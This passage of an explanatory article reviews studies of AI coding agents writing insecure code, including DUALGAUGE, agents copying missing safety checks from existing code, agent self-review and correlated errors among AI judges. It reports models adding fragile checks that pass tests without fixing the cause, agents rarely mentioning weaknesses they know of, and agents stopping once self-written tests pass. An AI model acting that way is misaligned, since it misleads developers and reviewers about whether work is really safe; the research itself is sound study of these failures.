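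| Combinations with a secure solution | Tasks observed | Tasks expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 52 |
| Exactly one | 22 | 68 |
| Two or more | 37 | 59 |

The successes are concentrated on a small group of tasks, and the failures overlap far more than they would if the combinations failed independently. On 17 of the 120 unsolved tasks, no combination wrote working code, so a missing safeguard may not have been the problem. On the other 103, at least one combination built the feature, but none built it securely. Part of the overlap is because the 13 combinations use only nine models.

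Using several agents would still have helped. The best single combination, Codex with GPT-5.4, made 31 tasks secure. A gate that refuses whenever any version refuses could have protected at most 59. A majority vote would have done much worse, because most combinations failed on most tasks.

Newer models have also found safeguards that every earlier model missed. Fable 5.1 was the only model to produce secure solutions for three tasks, including one in Home Assistant, a home-automation program. The original feature had let anyone on the network read an error log. The agent had not been told to protect the log, but while reading the surrounding code it noticed that the simplest way to serve a file skipped the login check, so it served the log another way.

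### Guards that stop only some attacks

SusVibes agents add a feature to an existing project. In *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), agents build a program from a written description alone, which is closer to N-version programming. Each of the 307 tasks has functional tests and security tests. A security test carries out a specific attack and passes if the attack does not achieve a specified result, so any defence that prevents that result is acceptable. The table gives the results for Python.

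| Agent | Passed every functional test | Passed every security test | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |

In C++ and JavaScript, the share that passed both ranged from 1.6% to 13.5%. OpenHands and Codex ran the same model, so the harness made a large difference.

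The combined scores make the programs look more dangerous than they are. In a sample of failures that Patir and colleagues examined, 14 of the 15 functional ones concerned the form of the output. For example, a model might write a command-line program when the tests were written for a web service. The descriptions had left such details open, so these failures reflect ambiguity in the descriptions more than unsafe code.

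The security failures are more relevant to the dose limiter. In nine of ten cases where a program failed to control its input, it contained a guard that didn't cover the attack. The limiter that rejects −5 units but accepts NaN has the same kind of fault. Codex passed 78.5% of the individual security tests in Python, but it passed every security test for a task on only half of the tasks.

Combining the agents' versions can help more when their guards are incomplete than when they are missing. If one version blocks negative doses and another blocks NaN, a gate that refuses an input whenever either version does will block both. A test-by-test comparison would show whether the agents' guards miss the same attacks, but Patir and colleagues report only totals.

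### Existing code as a common cause

Agents that add a feature to the same product read the same existing code as well as the same specification, and they may copy the code's mistakes. For example, a pump maker's existing limiter for another drug might lack the check for negative doses. If three agents use it as a model for the new limiter, all three may leave out the check.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether a missing safety check in existing code affects the code an agent writes. They used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions with identical instructions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check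 and one where it didn't. A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the error no longer crashed it.

One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build a file path by appending a two-byte identifier to the parent directory's path. Without a length check, the program writes past the end of the space reserved for the path if the parent path is already too long. Another file in the project did much the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file and included a length check if the file had one, but omitted it otherwise.

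All five agents produced secure solutions less often when the surrounding code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points, with the largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%.

Such a drop can make voting useless. Suppose three versions fail at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, and independently once the surrounding code is fixed. When that code is secure, a majority fails 2.3% of the time, compared with 9% for a single version. When it is insecure, a majority fails 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a single version. If half of all projects were insecure, a version would fail 34% of the time on average, but 51% of the time when another version had failed on the same project. The versions' failures would therefore be correlated even if the specification were perfect.

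When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's existing style, a request many companies would think harmless, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened to between 39 and 55 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs or giving them a general security reminder narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure solutions every time in secure surroundings and 68% of the time in insecure ones.

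The effect was much smaller when agents had no need to read the existing code. In a second experiment, three agents built web applications in a folder that already contained unrelated applications. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications with weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new one made little consistent difference. Agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns instead of writing less secure code in general.

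The C and C++ figures probably overstate the effect in an average project, because Sun and colleagues chose places with similar code nearby and edited that code to make the contrast clear. They also don't report whether different agents failed on the same tasks. But every agent was affected in the same direction, as a common cause would produce. The practical remedy is to repair the existing limiter before asking anyone to write a new one, because agents copy the checks in existing code as well as its omissions.

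### Review by the same agent or another one

Agents can often identify a weakness in their own code when asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable programs that three agents had written in insecure surroundings and asked each agent, in the same conversation, whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the relevant weakness in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 worst, at 64.2%. The agents rarely mentioned the weakness unasked, warning about it in between 0% and 11.8% of the final messages that accompanied vulnerable programs, depending on the agent.

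Asking for a review therefore takes little effort and is worthwhile. But Sun and colleagues asked only about vulnerable programs, so nobody knows how often the same question would produce false alarms about secure ones. They also didn't test whether the agents could fix the vulnerabilities they found.

Models can fail to repair a weakness even when it is known. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, known vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes a similar finding, that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. So some of the solutions Sun and colleagues counted as secure may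 not have been, because they tested only whether one known input still caused a crash.

#### Do reviewers miss the same mistakes?

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed.

*DUALGAUGE* contains relevant measurements, although Patir and colleagues collected them for another purpose. They had three models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 medium and Claude Opus 4.7) judge 307 test results that people had already labelled. For security tests, each judge could see the program, the attack, a record of what the program did and the outcome the attack must not achieve. Patir and colleagues don't report how often two judges were wrong together, but this can be estimated from their agreement statistics. If about half of the results were passes, each judge was wrong in about 10% of cases and any two were wrong together in 3% to 5%, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent.

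So the judges probably shared errors, even though they came from two companies and were shown the required outcome. The size of the excess depends on the assumed share of passes, and mistakes in the human labels would also look like shared errors. Outside programming, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

A reviewer who works from the same incomplete specification may have a further blind spot, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues the point without measuring it, and the gripper program in *PLCWorld* is a single case. The agent reviews in Sun and colleagues' study don't test it either. A missing length check is a mistake in any program, so a reviewer can find it from the code alone. A reviewer could also find the missing check for negative doses that way, but the code wouldn't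 show that the doctors meant four hours from the end of a dose.

Agents that write their own tests have the same problem. Patir and colleagues found that agents stopped revising their code once it passed these tests. A guard that covered only the attacks the agent had thought of passed, so the agent left it unchanged.

Human reviewers can ask the doctors, but their reviews are expensive. Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.1's run on the SusVibes tasks created about $7,800 of review work, or roughly $39 for each of its 200 solutions, because nobody could tell which solutions were secure without reading all of them. Generating all 200 cost $672.

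Some of that effort may be better spent on the specification before any agent starts building. In Mitsui's tests, models were far better at spotting an open point when they reviewed the requirement alone. The doctors' answer to a question raised at that stage would become a testable rule for every agent.
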